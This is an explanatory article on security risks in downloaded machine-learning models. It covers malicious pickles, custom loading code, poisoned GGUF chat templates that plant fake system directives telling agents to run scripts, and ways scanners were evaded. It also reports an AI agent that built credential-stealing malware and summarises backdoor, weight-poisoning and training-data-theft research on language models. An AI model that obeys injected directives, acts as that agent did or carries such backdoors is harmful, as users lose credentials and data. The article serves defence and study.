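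The victim can lose control of the whole machine. An account called star23 uploaded ten models containing reverse shells, which gave a stranger a command line on the computer of anyone who loaded a model. The shells connected to addresses in Sri Lanka, Germany, Poland and elsewhere, even though the models carried a "for research use" label and a warning not to download them.

Keras, another machine-learning framework, has a similar weakness. A Keras model can include a Lambda layer, which can hold any Python function. Older files store that function as compiled code.

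PyTorch can read pickles in a restricted way. With the setting weights_only=True, the default since version 2.6, it rebuilds only tensors and simple values such as numbers and text, and does not load other functions. Users of older versions have to turn the setting on themselves, and anyone who turns it off for a model that won't load otherwise is using ordinary pickle again.

### Custom loading code

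Some models use an architecture that the Transformers library doesn't include, so their publishers supply the Python code for it, as DeepSeek did for its language model R1.

To load a model that comes with its own Python code, the user gives the model's name and sets trust_remote_code to True. The library downloads config.json, whose auto_map entry names a Python file in the repository, and imports that file. Python runs a file's top-level code during import, so harmful code can finish running before the library reads any weights. PyTorch Hub similarly runs a repository's hubconf.py, subject to the trust_repo setting.

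The victim can lose as much as with a malicious pickle, but must first give permission. Siddiq and colleagues read more than 600 online discussions about the two settings to find out how well developers understand that permission. Many of the writers thought trust_remote_code only let the library read a model's metadata, and others confused it with revision pinning. The discussions came from a keyword search, and the two people who selected them agreed only moderately on which were relevant, so they can't be used to estimate how common these mistakes are among developers.

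When a user pins a model to one revision, the pin doesn't cover other files that the model's code downloads. On Hugging Face, the code checker Bandit produced 3,803 warnings about code that downloaded files from the hub without pinning a revision.

### Chat templates in GGUF files

A chat model takes in one continuous piece of text. Before each reply, the software running the model combines the conversation into that form and marks who wrote each part. It does this with a chat template, a small program in a language called Jinja. The template can also add a system message, which gives the model standing instructions that the user doesn't normally see.

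GGUF is a popular file format for running language models on a personal computer with programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio. A GGUF file contains the template as well as the weights. The format also standardises quantised models, which can be 50–75% smaller than the originals, according to Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*.

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues rated GGUF as not vulnerable to code injection. That rating is still fair for loading a file, because llama.cpp and similar programs run templates in a restricted environment that can't reach the operating system. But an attacker can get around this restriction by using a template to add text to the conversation, which is its normal purpose.

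*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes two campaigns that did this. Düzgün found them for the security project Malspark.

One account, Mir2k, published two "uncensored" models, altered to refuse fewer requests. Each had a Windows program hidden at the end of its GGUF file. Software loads a model's tensors from positions listed at the start of the file, so extra data after the last tensor doesn't affect the model. The models' chat templates were harmless until 26 November, when Mir2k replaced them with versions that contained an instruction to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. If a user ran that line, it extracted the hidden program from the model file and started it.

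The program, called ollie, gave the attacker remote control of the computer. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that it could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes, take pictures through the webcam and mine cryptocurrency while the machine was idle. It also targeted two kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

The other account, timdedid, targeted AI agents that can run commands. Its three models had nothing hidden after the weights. When a user's message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a fake system directive telling the agent to download and run a script. The phrase is so common that it would have triggered the attack in many ordinary conversations. The researchers couldn't recover what the script would have installed, so the harm it could have done is unknown.

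After the model was loaded, both attacks still needed either a person to paste a command or an agent with permission to run one. Pillar Security had demonstrated hidden instructions in GGUF templates earlier, in 2025, and reported them to Hugging Face and LM Studio. TechIntelPro's *Pillar Security Exposes Poisoned GGUF Templates Threat on Hugging Face* reports that neither company classed them as a direct vulnerability, which left users to check models for themselves. The need for a further step after loading may explain that decision. The companies' position had some merit because the template was working as intended, but few users know that a model file contains a template, and fewer know how to read one.

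### What Safetensors closes

A Safetensors file contains numbers and a description of where each tensor begins and ends. Unlike a pickle, it has no instructions for fetching or calling functions, so switching from pickle to Safetensors removes that way of running code.

Safetensors also prevents Mir2k's method of hiding a program after the weights. According to Düzgün, its standard loader rejects any file that the declared tensors don't fill exactly.

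Safetensors can't make the rest of a repository safe, because it stores only the weights. The library also needs instructions for computing with them. If the model's architecture is unusual, those instructions come from the repository's own Python code, and the user must still decide whether to enable trust_remote_code. The chat template is usually in a separate file, where an attacker can change it without touching the weights.

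| What the attacker alters | What has to happen | What the victim can lose | Does Safetensors help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pickle file | The user loads it without restrictions | Anything the user's account can reach | Yes, if the user loads the Safetensors file instead |
| Custom Python code | The user permits the code to run | Anything the user's account can reach | No |
| A chat template | A person or an agent follows the added instructions | Whatever the resulting command can reach | No, although it leaves no room for a program after the weights |

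The condition in the first row matters because a repository can offer the same model in several formats. Custom code can also open a pickle, so a user who chooses Safetensors weights but allows the custom code could still load one. About two-thirds of the weaknesses that the code scanner Semgrep classified in custom code on Hugging Face involved unsafe ways of rebuilding saved objects.

### An AI agent's credential stealer

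On 24 November 2026, a new Hugging Face account published a model that used all three methods. The security company JFrog analysed the model, and ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the findings.

The model llama-3.2-1b-tuned was named as if it were a fine-tuned version of one of Meta's Llama models, but its files contained a credential-stealing program instead of weights. Its config.json pointed the client library to the attacker's Python files. Two pickle files contained the same program, and the chat template was written to escape the restricted environment in which Transformers runs templates.

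A user with current software was mainly at risk from the Python files. PyTorch's default setting would have blocked the pickles, and Transformers would have restricted what the template could do. However, some servers that run models for other programs process templates with plain Jinja, which lacks those restrictions. On such a server, the template alone could have run the program.

The program collected environment variables, which are settings passed to a program at startup that often include passwords. It also looked for a token used by Kubernetes, a system for managing containers on many machines. It then used a write token included in its code to upload what it found to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. A company watching its network would have seen only a connection to Hugging Face, which is normal for a machine that loads models.

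The program ran on the machine where it was created fourteen seconds after the upload and published that machine's secrets, including an OpenAI key, a database password and a list of tasks. From these, JFrog concluded with high confidence that the author was ARTEX, an AI agent for attacking computer systems, running on OpenAI's model GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent, so it isn't clear how much of the plan the agent came up with itself.

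The account then published nine malformed repositories, apparently to test how a tokenizer loader would handle them. Five hours after the first model, it published another, mistral-7b-utterance, which had no weights. The repository contained no pickle file for a pickle scanner to examine, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. JFrog found no data from real victims in the two repositories meant to receive it.

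Malicious material on a model hub doesn't always involve a model. At the end of November, JFrog also found 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces advertising cheating tools for the game Roblox, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*. The pages led users through GitHub to another website, which told them to paste a command into Windows. Like Mir2k, these attackers relied on people running a command they didn't understand, but they used Hugging Face only to advertise.

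### What hub scanners inspect

Hugging Face scans every upload with several programs. ClamAV compares files with known malware, PickleScan lists the functions a pickle would import, and TruffleHog searches for leaked credentials. Hugging Face also uses scanners from two security companies, JFrog and Protect AI.

Listing functions is quick and doesn't require running the file, but it produces false alarms. In pickle files, Zhao and colleagues found 3,775 uses of getattr, a function that looks up part of an object by name. Hugging Face labels it unsafe because an attacker could use it to reach a dangerous function, but the researchers found no case of anyone doing so.

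Scanners can also miss a dangerous function. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two models that had apparently gone unnoticed for more than eight months before the security company ReversingLabs discovered them. Their creator had put a deliberate error after the harmful instructions. Python carries out a pickle's instructions as it reads them, so the harmful ones would run before Python reached the error. PickleScan stopped at the error and didn't report the functions before it.

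The files were also in an unusual archive format, 7z, which PyTorch's ordinary loading function can't open. This may have helped them get past the scanner, but it also made them less dangerous to ordinary users. ReversingLabs thought the files looked like a test of a new technique. Hugging Face removed the models and improved PickleScan's handling of broken files.

A newer report suggests that malicious pickles could still get past scanners in 2026. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) describes a 10.2-kilobyte pickle that had been online for three days and downloaded 108 times. Every scanner had either reported no issue or not yet finished. This is one person's account and has not been independently confirmed, but when a hub publishes files before all its scans finish, users can download them before they have been fully checked.

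Scanners for model files do little to detect malicious Python code. Siddiq and colleagues ran ClamAV, PickleScan and two similar programs on the repositories they had collected. None flagged any of the code that could run during loading, even though other tools found thousands of weaknesses in it. These scanners mostly inspect saved model files, so a clean result for the weights doesn't show that the accompanying code is safe.

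According to ThreatRoundup, antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on the two live Mir2k GGUF files. One file had about half a megabyte of filler after the hidden program, enough to defeat a scanner that reads only the last few kilobytes. In the other, the attacker had compressed the program, which removed the patterns that scanners recognise.

Malspark's tool, gguf-radar, compares a file's length with the position of its last tensor, so it can detect extra data without recognising the program inside. It also examines the template and can rebuild the file without the extra data, leaving the weights unchanged. This kind of scanner can't inspect anything outside the file, such as the command that the fake Privacy Filter downloaded from another website.

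### Flaws in safe modes

Developers of machine-learning software have tried to make loading models safe while keeping the convenience of storing a whole model in one file. In 2025, *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* examined several of these attempts and found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let an attacker run arbitrary code.

Some of the flaws were in Keras's "safe mode". A current Keras file is a ZIP archive that describes the network in JSON, a text format for data. Safe mode, which is on by default, is supposed to refuse Lambda layers from untrusted files. The researchers found ways around it, including its first officially recognised vulnerabilities.

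Loading a text description in a format like JSON can be dangerous, though people tend to regard such formats as safe because text can't run by itself. The loader has to turn the description into working Python objects. If the description can specify which objects to create and the loader doesn't check them properly, an attacker can get much the same result as with a pickle.

Other formats restrict that choice in different ways:

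- Skops, a format for models made with the scikit-learn library, rejects unfamiliar types of object until the user approves them. This works only if the user can tell which types are dangerous.
- ONNX describes a network using a fixed set of mathematical operations. The loader doesn't need the author's Python code, but some scikit-learn models can't be expressed this way.
- A weights-only file leaves out the network's design, so the user has to get the code for it somewhere else. If they copy that code from the same stranger who supplied the weights, they have gained very little.

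The researchers also surveyed people who use machine learning and found that reassuring names and documentation made them more likely to trust a setting. A name like "safe mode" could therefore encourage someone to open a file they would otherwise have avoided. The setting is still worth leaving on, because when it is off, an attacker can run code through a Keras file without finding a flaw.

### Counting malicious models

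Three studies of Hugging Face give very different figures, partly because they counted different things:

| Study | What the researchers examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues (2024) | 705,991 models, over more than three months | Models with malicious code in pickle or Keras files | 91 |
| Siddiq and colleagues (2026) | 2,107,935 repositories | Repositories with custom Python code, harmful or not | 36,697 (1.74%) |
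| Düzgün (2026) | 3,273,389 repositories, on one day | Malicious GGUF models | 5 |

Zhao and colleagues built a scanner called MalHug and ran it on a copy of Hugging Face kept by Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. It extracted suspicious code from model files without running it, then traced where the code sent information. For example, it would flag a program that read a computer's settings and passed them to an internet connection as a likely theft. Experienced researchers reviewed the results by hand. Of the 91 models they identified, 76 used pickle and 15 used Lambda layers. Some were proofs of concept, which demonstrate an attack without doing direct harm.

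Siddiq and colleagues looked for a "custom_code" label or certain file names, such as those beginning with "modeling_", to find repositories whose code might run during loading. Almost two-thirds of the repositories they found on Hugging Face were for generating text. Across the five platforms, they could trace 67,009 Python files from the loading code, 52% of those collected, and they checked these for weaknesses. The number of files the loading code can reach may be a little higher, because Python programs can decide what to import while they run, and an analysis that only reads the code can miss those imports.

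The 1.74% therefore measures how often users may have to decide whether to trust someone's code, not the chance of downloading malware. Dividing 91 by 36,697 would not give the share of custom code that is malicious, because MalHug examined model files from an earlier period rather than this code.

The other two studies counted different kinds of attack. Zhao and colleagues found about one malicious model in 7,800, and Düzgün found about one in 655,000, but MalHug didn't look for attacks through GGUF, and Düzgün's total doesn't include malicious pickles. A single attack could therefore appear in one count and not the other, so the difference in rates doesn't show that Hugging Face became 84 times safer.

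The studies also covered different lengths of time. The malicious models and dataset scripts that MalHug found dated from March 2022 to June 2024. Malspark's scan on 26 November 2026 could include only repositories that were still online, so it excluded the 13 repositories from the AI agent's account, which had disappeared two days earlier.

Even the totals of models examined are not comparable. MalHug's total of 705,991 included 133,058 repositories with no model files. Malspark's scan covered 3.27 million repositories but analysed 572,184 chat templates, according to ThreatRoundup. Nobody knows how many malicious models either study missed, and Zhao and colleagues note that there was no good collection of known examples for testing scanners.

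The number of infected computers could be far lower than Malspark's figure of 2,428 downloads, and Düzgün gives no count of them. Malspark's headline refers to "2400+ Victims", but Düzgün points out that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. The two Mir2k models accounted for 1,946 of the downloads, and anyone who downloaded them before 26 November received the hidden program without the template that explained how to start it. Later downloaders still had to run the command.

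The downloads continued after the scan. 黃's report for the Hong Kong news site HK01, *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, gives a total of 2,807 downloads by 29 November, by which time Hugging Face had taken down all five models.

### Isolation on the user's machine

A user who can't be sure that a model is harmless can limit what its code can reach by loading it in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files and programs. A container is a lighter alternative that separates a program from the rest of the machine but shares the machine's operating system. In either case, the user should keep personal files and passwords out of the environment and delete it afterwards.

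Some platforms provide isolation themselves. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* notes that Kaggle relies mainly on running models in its own cloud notebooks and doesn't publicly document any scanning for malware. This isolation doesn't protect someone who downloads a model from Kaggle and loads it on a laptop.

A container protects much less if it holds valuable credentials. The AI agent's program was written to read the environment variables of a container's first process, where many companies put the passwords their software needs. It could steal them without escaping from the container.

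Attackers have used similar methods against ordinary Python packages. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) describes two malicious releases of a Microsoft package that collected credentials for Hugging Face and other services. The malicious code also tried to request new access tokens from cloud providers, so a victim who replaced every stored password might still have been exposed. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder recommends deleting build environments after each job, using credentials that expire within an hour, and allowing connections only to addresses on an approved list.

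The same advice works for loading models, but it needs one adjustment because a company that uses Hugging Face will probably put it on the approved list, and the AI agent's program sent its stolen data there. ThreatRoundup suggests letting servers download from Hugging Face but blocking requests that create commits. A company can go further by downloading and checking the files on one machine, then loading them on another with no internet connection.

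Chat templates need extra precautions because they can cause harm outside the machine that runs the model. Someone might run a Mir2k model in a virtual machine, then copy the PowerShell command from its answer and run it on their ordinary computer. That particular command would probably fail there, because it looks for the hidden program in a GGUF file on the same machine. A command that downloaded a program from the internet would work without that file.

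Users can avoid the altered template by using llama.cpp's --chat-template-file option to load a template they have read. If they let an agent run commands, they can also put it in a virtual machine and require it to ask before each command. That requirement would have given a user the chance to stop timdedid's script, provided they noticed that a simple question had led the agent to download something.

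## Harm through altered weights

Isolation limits what a model's code can reach, but it doesn't correct the model's answers. Suppose the survey company loads the property developer's altered bird-call network on a machine with no internet connection, from a Safetensors file that every scanner has passed. The network still misses the owls on the developer's land, because the fault is in the weights it uses to identify birds, and the file contains no code for a scanner to find.

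Anyone with write access to a repository that people use can cause harm by altering a model's weights. This can also affect people who never load the model, such as the planners who read the survey.

Weights can also hide malware. Jiang and colleagues mention EvilModel, a technique that spreads a malicious program's bytes across a network's parameters. Isolation still helps here because other software has to extract and run those bytes, whereas a backdoor requires only normal use of the model.

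### The two conditions for a backdoor

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, define a backdoored network by two conditions:

- On ordinary inputs, it is accurate enough for the user to accept it. The user may check this on private test data that the attacker never sees.
- On inputs that contain the trigger, it gives the attacker's output instead of the one an honestly trained network would give.

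The attacker can choose the exact output or accept any wrong answer. To plant a backdoor, Gu and colleagues copied some of the training examples, added the trigger to the copies, changed their labels and trained the network on the originals and the copies together. They did not add any layers, so the change was not visible in the network's design.

The first test used a network that classifies handwritten digits, with a few bright pixels in the corner of the image as the trigger. One version was trained to classify each triggered digit as the next one up, and it did so more than 99% of the time. Its average error on clean digits was 0.48%, slightly lower than the 0.50% of the network without the backdoor.

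### Stop signs and a second sign task

Gu and colleagues then attacked a network that finds traffic signs in photographs taken from a car. Each trigger was about the size of a Post-it note, and the attack was supposed to make the network read a stop sign as a speed limit:

| Trigger | Average accuracy on clean signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | – |
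| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The attack also worked outside the dataset. The researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The network with the bomb trigger recognised only 76.3% of clean speed-limit signs, compared with 88.3% for the honestly trained network, a gap that does not show in the averages. A user who checked each type of sign separately might have become suspicious.

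In a further experiment, a user downloads a backdoored network for American signs and adapts it to Swedish ones. The user keeps the layers that detect shapes and retrains the last three from scratch on clean Swedish images. On clean signs, the adapted network scored 74.9%, compared with 72.7% for a network adapted from one without a backdoor. With the trigger present, the backdoored network's adaptation scored 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other.

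This effect is much weaker than in the original network. The researchers strengthened it by finding the neurons that responded to the trigger and multiplying their input weights by 20. Accuracy on triggered signs then fell to 45.1%, about 25 points below a network without the backdoor, but accuracy on clean signs also dropped, to 68.3%. The 25% drop in the paper's abstract comes from this stronger version. The backdoor also survived easily because the user never retrained the layers that detected the trigger.

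Gu and colleagues also checked how people obtained models from the Caffe Model Zoo, a popular collection of 39 models at the time. The download script compared files with published hashes, but 22 entries had no hash, and another model's hash did not match its file. That model's page had 49 stars, and none of its 24 comments mentioned the mismatch. The researchers suspected that the owner had forgotten to update the hash, but a malicious replacement could have gone unnoticed in the same way.

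### Weights that stay poisoned after fine-tuning

Many users retrain all of a model's weights, which could overwrite a backdoor. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, looked for weights that would still contain one afterwards. They wrote the attacker's aim as:

$$\theta_P = \arg\min_{\theta} \; L_P(\mathrm{FT}(\theta))$$

θ stands for the weights the attacker publishes, and FT(θ) for those weights after the victim fine-tunes them. The poisoning loss, L_P, is lower the more reliably the model gives the attacker's label on triggered inputs. "Arg min" means choosing the θ that minimizes this loss. The attacker also wants the victim's own loss, L_FT, to be about as low as it would be with honest weights, so that the victim notices nothing.

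The attacker can't calculate FT(θ) exactly because she doesn't control the victim's training. Kurita and colleagues therefore considered a single small step of it. The gradient of a loss lists how quickly the loss would rise as each weight increased, and fine-tuning moves the weights against the gradient of L_FT. To find out what this does to the backdoor, the attacker multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds up the results. A positive total means that the victim's step also strengthens the backdoor, and a negative total means that it weakens it. She then trains her weights to minimise:

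$$L_P(\theta) + \lambda \max\left(0,\; -\nabla L_P(\theta)^{T}\, \nabla L_{FT}(\theta)\right)$$

The first term plants the backdoor. The second penalizes conflict between the two gradients, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a model with only two weights, gradients of (2, 1) and (1, −3) have a dot product of 2 − 3 = −1, so the penalty is λ. With (2, 1) and (1, −1), the dot product is 1 and the penalty is zero. An attacker who doesn't have the victim's data can estimate L_FT from public data for a similar task.

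Kurita and colleagues combined this with a change to the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words or pieces of words in a language model. They chose rare triggers such as "cf" and gave them the average embedding of ten words associated with the label they wanted, such as "great" for a positive film review. Since "cf" hardly ever appears in the victim's data, fine-tuning barely changes its embedding.

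They tested the combined method on BERT, a language model from 2018, and measured it after the victim's fine-tuning. The clean scores below are accuracy for film reviews and, for the other tasks, macro F1, which takes account of both missed cases and false alarms:

| Task | Attacker's data | Triggered inputs given the attacker's label | Clean score | Honest model's clean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
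| Judging film reviews | The victim's | 100% | 92.3 | 92.9 |
| Judging film reviews | Other film reviews | 100% | 92.2 | 92.9 |
| Finding offensive posts | The victim's | 100% | 79.3 | 80.2 |
| Finding offensive posts | A different set of comments | 96.7% | 80.7 | 80.2 |
| Finding spam | The victim's | 57.8% | 98.8 | 99.0 |
| Finding spam | A different set of emails | 60.5% | 68.8 | 99.0 |

When the attacker lacked the victim's data, the attack on the spam filter failed the first condition, because the filter became so inaccurate that few people would keep it. Kurita and colleagues think spam was harder to attack because the emails contained such strong signs of being spam. On film reviews, the method's advantage over ordinary poisoning was clearest when the attacker used other film reviews. Ordinary poisoning then changed the classification of only 14.5% of triggered reviews and reduced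 accuracy on clean reviews to 83.1%.

The victim's training settings mattered too. When the researchers raised the learning rate, the size of each training step, from 0.00002 to 0.00005, the attack's success on film reviews fell from 100% to 65%. Accuracy on clean reviews also fell, to 90.1%, which is a drawback to raising the rate as a precaution.

Triggers can be familiar names as well as strange words. When the researchers used the names of five technology companies as triggers, the model classified every negative review containing a trigger as positive and was 92% accurate on clean text. A company could benefit from such a backdoor without inserting a trigger, because people write its name anyway.

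### Backdoors in newer language models

*BadNets* and the work on BERT are early studies of networks that choose from a short list of labels. A model that writes text gives an attacker more options. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) describes backdoors that make a model reproduce a chosen text of up to 10,000 characters, long enough for a harmful program that a user might copy. It also found that harmless fine-tuning could weaken the backdoor, even when the data lacked the trigger, if the fine-tuning updates conflicted with those that had planted the backdoor. This fits Kurita and colleagues' reasoning about gradients.

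Fine-tuning may weaken a backdoor without removing it. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input rather than a particular word. The researchers planted a backdoor that made a model reveal its system message, then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by subject. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean base.

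One round of training on one unrelated task is a fairly mild test. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) uses a harder one, retraining the model first on clean examples of the task the attacker poisoned, then on programming and mathematics. This sequence is closer to what happens on a hub, where people often fine-tune models that others have already fine-tuned.

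Fine-tuning can activate a backdoor. In *Watch your steps* (2025), the altered models perform well on safety tests until the user fine-tunes them, then insert advertisements, refuse reasonable requests or comply with harmful ones, depending on what the attacker chose. The attacker doesn't need to know the user's fine-tuning data, but the hidden behaviour may not appear if it conflicts with the user's task. The experiments covered several small language models.

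Whether fine-tuning activates an attack hidden in a model's weights can depend heavily on the training data. *All-in-One* (October 2026) presents an attack that is activated by changes users make to a model after downloading it. The attack was not designed to be activated by fine-tuning, but the researchers tested this on an altered version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. On WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, 100 steps of training were enough to activate the attack. It succeeded 71% of the time at inserting chosen content and 93% at switching on a backdoor, and its success rate was still high after 1,500 steps. On CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises, the content insertion never appeared and the backdoor reached only 14% before fading. The researchers don't yet know which kinds of data activate the attack, so a user could not choose safe data in advance.

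### Quantisation and merging

Quantisation can activate hidden behaviour because it rounds the weights. If a format keeps one decimal place, for example, weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3, so an attacker can adjust a weight within that range without changing the rounded result. Across billions of weights, this may give the attacker enough freedom to make a model that behaves badly only after quantisation. *Watch your steps* credits Egashira and colleagues with demonstrating attacks of this kind in 2024 and 2025.

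A volunteer could test the original model, find nothing wrong and unknowingly publish a quantised copy in which the backdoor is active. Users of the copy would be safer testing the file they intend to run.

Merging combines the weights of several models, usually without further training that could overwrite a backdoor, although mixing in other weights might dilute it. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) cites earlier studies in which malicious adapters kept their backdoors after being combined with harmless ones, but it does not test merging itself.

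### Base models that collect their users' data

An attacker can also alter a model to steal the data that people use to fine-tune it. Suppose the clinic from earlier downloads an altered general-purpose image model, trains it on patients' scans and publishes the result. The attacker may then be able to recover scans from the published model, although the clinic believes it has kept them private.

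Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, showed how to prepare a base model so that fine-tuning copies some of the training examples into its weights. The basic part is a single unit of the network, which computes:

$$h = \max(0,\; w \cdot x + b)$$

The input x is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a scan. The unit multiplies them by its weights w, adds up the results and a number b (the bias), and outputs zero if the total is negative. The attacker chooses w and b so that only a small fraction of inputs produce a positive total. When an input does, training changes w by some amount times x, and changes b by that amount. Dividing the change in w by the change in b therefore gives x.

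Take an input with just two pixels, (0.8, 0.6), and a unit with w = (1, 1) and b = −1. The total is 0.4, so the unit responds. Suppose training then subtracts 10 times the input from w and 10 from b:

| | First weight | Second weight | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| After | −7 | −5 | −11 |
| Change | −8 | −6 | −10 |
| Change divided by −10 | 0.8 | 0.6 | – |

The last row is the original input. The attacker made the model, so she knows the "before" values, and she can read the "after" values from the published file.

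The unit must then stay off, or later examples would mix with the one it has stored. It does in this example, because pixel values between 0 and 1 can only make the new total lower than −11. Feng and Tramèr call such a unit a data trap. They connected it to the model's output so strongly that any input that activated it would almost certainly get a random label. When that label is wrong, training makes a large update that switches the unit off. With ten possible labels, this should happen about nine times in ten.

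Researchers first used altered weights to capture small training photographs in a simple network, and most of the copies were almost indistinguishable from the originals. They then adapted the method to two widely used models, recovering recognisable greyscale pictures from the image model ViT and nearly perfect sentences from the language model BERT. Across several tasks, they reconstructed dozens of training examples.

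The attack on these larger models works only if the victim trains all the weights, and the traps reduce accuracy somewhat. A trap that fails to switch off can also ruin the whole training run, and Feng and Tramèr report results only from runs where this didn't happen. They argue that a victim would probably retry a failed run with different settings.

An attacker who can only send queries can still find out whether a particular scan was in the training data. She prepares the model to respond to that scan, then compares its answers before and after fine-tuning. This worked every time in Feng and Tramèr's experiments. They could also recover whole images from a simple network with fewer than 10,000 queries.

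Attacks using Feng and Tramèr's altered models came close to the theoretical worst case for differential privacy, a method that adds noise during training to limit what a model reveals about any one example. Developers often add relatively little noise because they assume real attacks will be much weaker than that worst case.

*Privacy Backdoors* (2024), a separate paper with the same main title, also used altered base models to identify more reliably which examples were in the training data. It recommends that publishers release checksums, which would expose altered copies of well-known models.

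### Asking a chatbot for its training questions

*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to steal fine-tuning data from language models through ordinary queries. Before releasing a model, the attacker trains it to obey a special instruction that gives a word and asks for an exact copy of a training question beginning with it. A company then fine-tunes the model on its own questions and answers and offers it as a chatbot. When the attacker gives the chatbot the same instruction, it reproduces the company's questions.

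The attacker can guess the opening words of the private questions. Zhang and colleagues counted only 797 different opening words in a public set of 50,000 training examples, and a few were very common. They recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 private questions exactly in a realistic test, and up to 94.9% when they already knew the opening words. The alteration did not make the models noticeably worse. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the four models tested, scored 71.3 on a general-knowledge test both before and after.

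The attack relies on a common default in fine-tuning software, including Hugging Face's TRL library, which trains the model to predict the user's questions as well as the answers. Training on the answers alone should therefore make the attack much less effective. Zhang and colleagues tried other defences, such as training for longer and using differential privacy, but none worked well without making the model much less useful.

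Feng and Tramèr's attack required the victim to train the whole model, but two papers from 2026 extend data theft to other ways of fine-tuning. *MineGrad* (2026) recovers private data by tampering with both the base model and the LoRA modules, a common kind of adapter.

*From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) describes a backdoor in federated learning, in which several participants train a shared model on their own machines and exchange updates instead of data. The backdoor adds the same number to every feature that a layer outputs. The next step subtracts the average, which removes the added number, so the rest of the model works as before. In theory, the backdoor could store thousands of examples, each in its own slot. LoRA can train the rest of the model, but it is unsuitable for the layer that stores the examples.

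### How far a poisoned base model could spread

*A First Look at Model Supply Chain* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mapped which models on Hugging Face came from which others. On 25 June 2025 the site had 1,817,398 public models, and the descriptions of 540,838 of them named a base model. Of these derivatives, 79% were made by fine-tuning (including adapters), 19% by quantisation and 2% by merging.

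A few base models have thousands of derivatives. Qwen1.5-0.5B, a small language model, had 32,497 direct derivatives. The ten largest families together contained 173,593 models, almost a third of all those with a recorded relation. Anyone able to change the base model of one of these families could affect thousands of other models.

Poisoning a base model would not change all of its existing derivatives. A fine-tuned or quantised model is usually a finished copy with its own weights, so the poisoning would affect only copies made later. An adapter, however, needs the base model every time it runs. If the user's software fetches the latest version of the base, an existing adapter could start running with poisoned weights. Pinning the base model's revision prevents this.

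The poison could also pass through several generations of models. Chen and colleagues found chains that averaged 6 steps, with the longest reaching 40. The average is probably higher than a typical model's distance from its original base, because a merged model has several parents and so creates many overlapping chains.

Tracing the damage would be difficult because many publishers don't name the model they started from. Chen and colleagues examined 378 popular text-generation models by hand and found that 79 of the 201 that named no base model were built on one. Almost a third of the derivatives in the sample were therefore missing from the record of which models derive from which, and someone warning users about a poisoned base model would not know to contact the publishers of those derivatives.

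The map shows which models a backdoor could reach, but not how many would still contain it. Chen and colleagues measured how ordinary weaknesses passed from base models to derivatives. Adapters mostly left a model's vulnerability to prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text it processes) unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning of all the weights raised the success rate of these attacks by 16 to 36 percentage points. Merged models tended to resemble either their best or their worst parent. A backdoor might behave differently, since an attacker can design it to survive these changes.

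### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

By definition, a good backdoor doesn't show up in an accuracy test, because the first of its two conditions is that the model's accuracy stays normal. Even if one of the survey company's 10,000 test recordings contained both an owl and the faint tone, the backdoor would lower measured accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points.

Users often have no reliable figure to compare with anyway. In the 2022 audit of claimed accuracy, most of the claims that Jiang and colleagues could check were for a single type of model:

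| Type of model | Models examined | Models with claims they could check |
|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in images | 53 | 8 |
| Classifying images | 26 | 4 |
| Judging the sentiment of text | 160 | 136 |

The backdoored news classifier in *MetaBackdoor* was 0.13 points less accurate than the clean version, a much smaller gap than the differences of over 5 points the audit found for some models.

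### Looking for the trigger

A better test checks the second condition, whether triggered inputs produce the attacker's output. Kurita and colleagues proposed inserting each word in the vocabulary into sample texts and recording how often it changed the model's answer. A rare word that almost always produces the same label is suspicious. The triggers stood out clearly in their models for classifying film reviews and offensive posts, but were harder to see in the spam filter, where the attack was weaker.

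This scan assumes that the trigger is a single word and that the model chooses from a few labels. It would not find the trigger in *MetaBackdoor*, because no particular word activates that backdoor. To find the trigger in the bird network, the survey company would have to guess that it was a tone, then try different pitches and volumes in recordings of the right bird.

An investigator could also look inside the network. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in their traffic-sign network that responded only to the trigger, and suggested examining parts of a network that stay inactive during ordinary testing. But they already knew the trigger when they found these neurons. An investigator who didn't would have to work out whether an inactive group of neurons was malicious or just useful for rare inputs.

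Zhang and colleagues tested whether users could detect their data-stealing backdoor by asking a model in plain words to repeat its training questions and looking for unusually good results. This check did not reliably protect users. *MineGrad* calls for defences that users can verify when they fine-tune with adapters.

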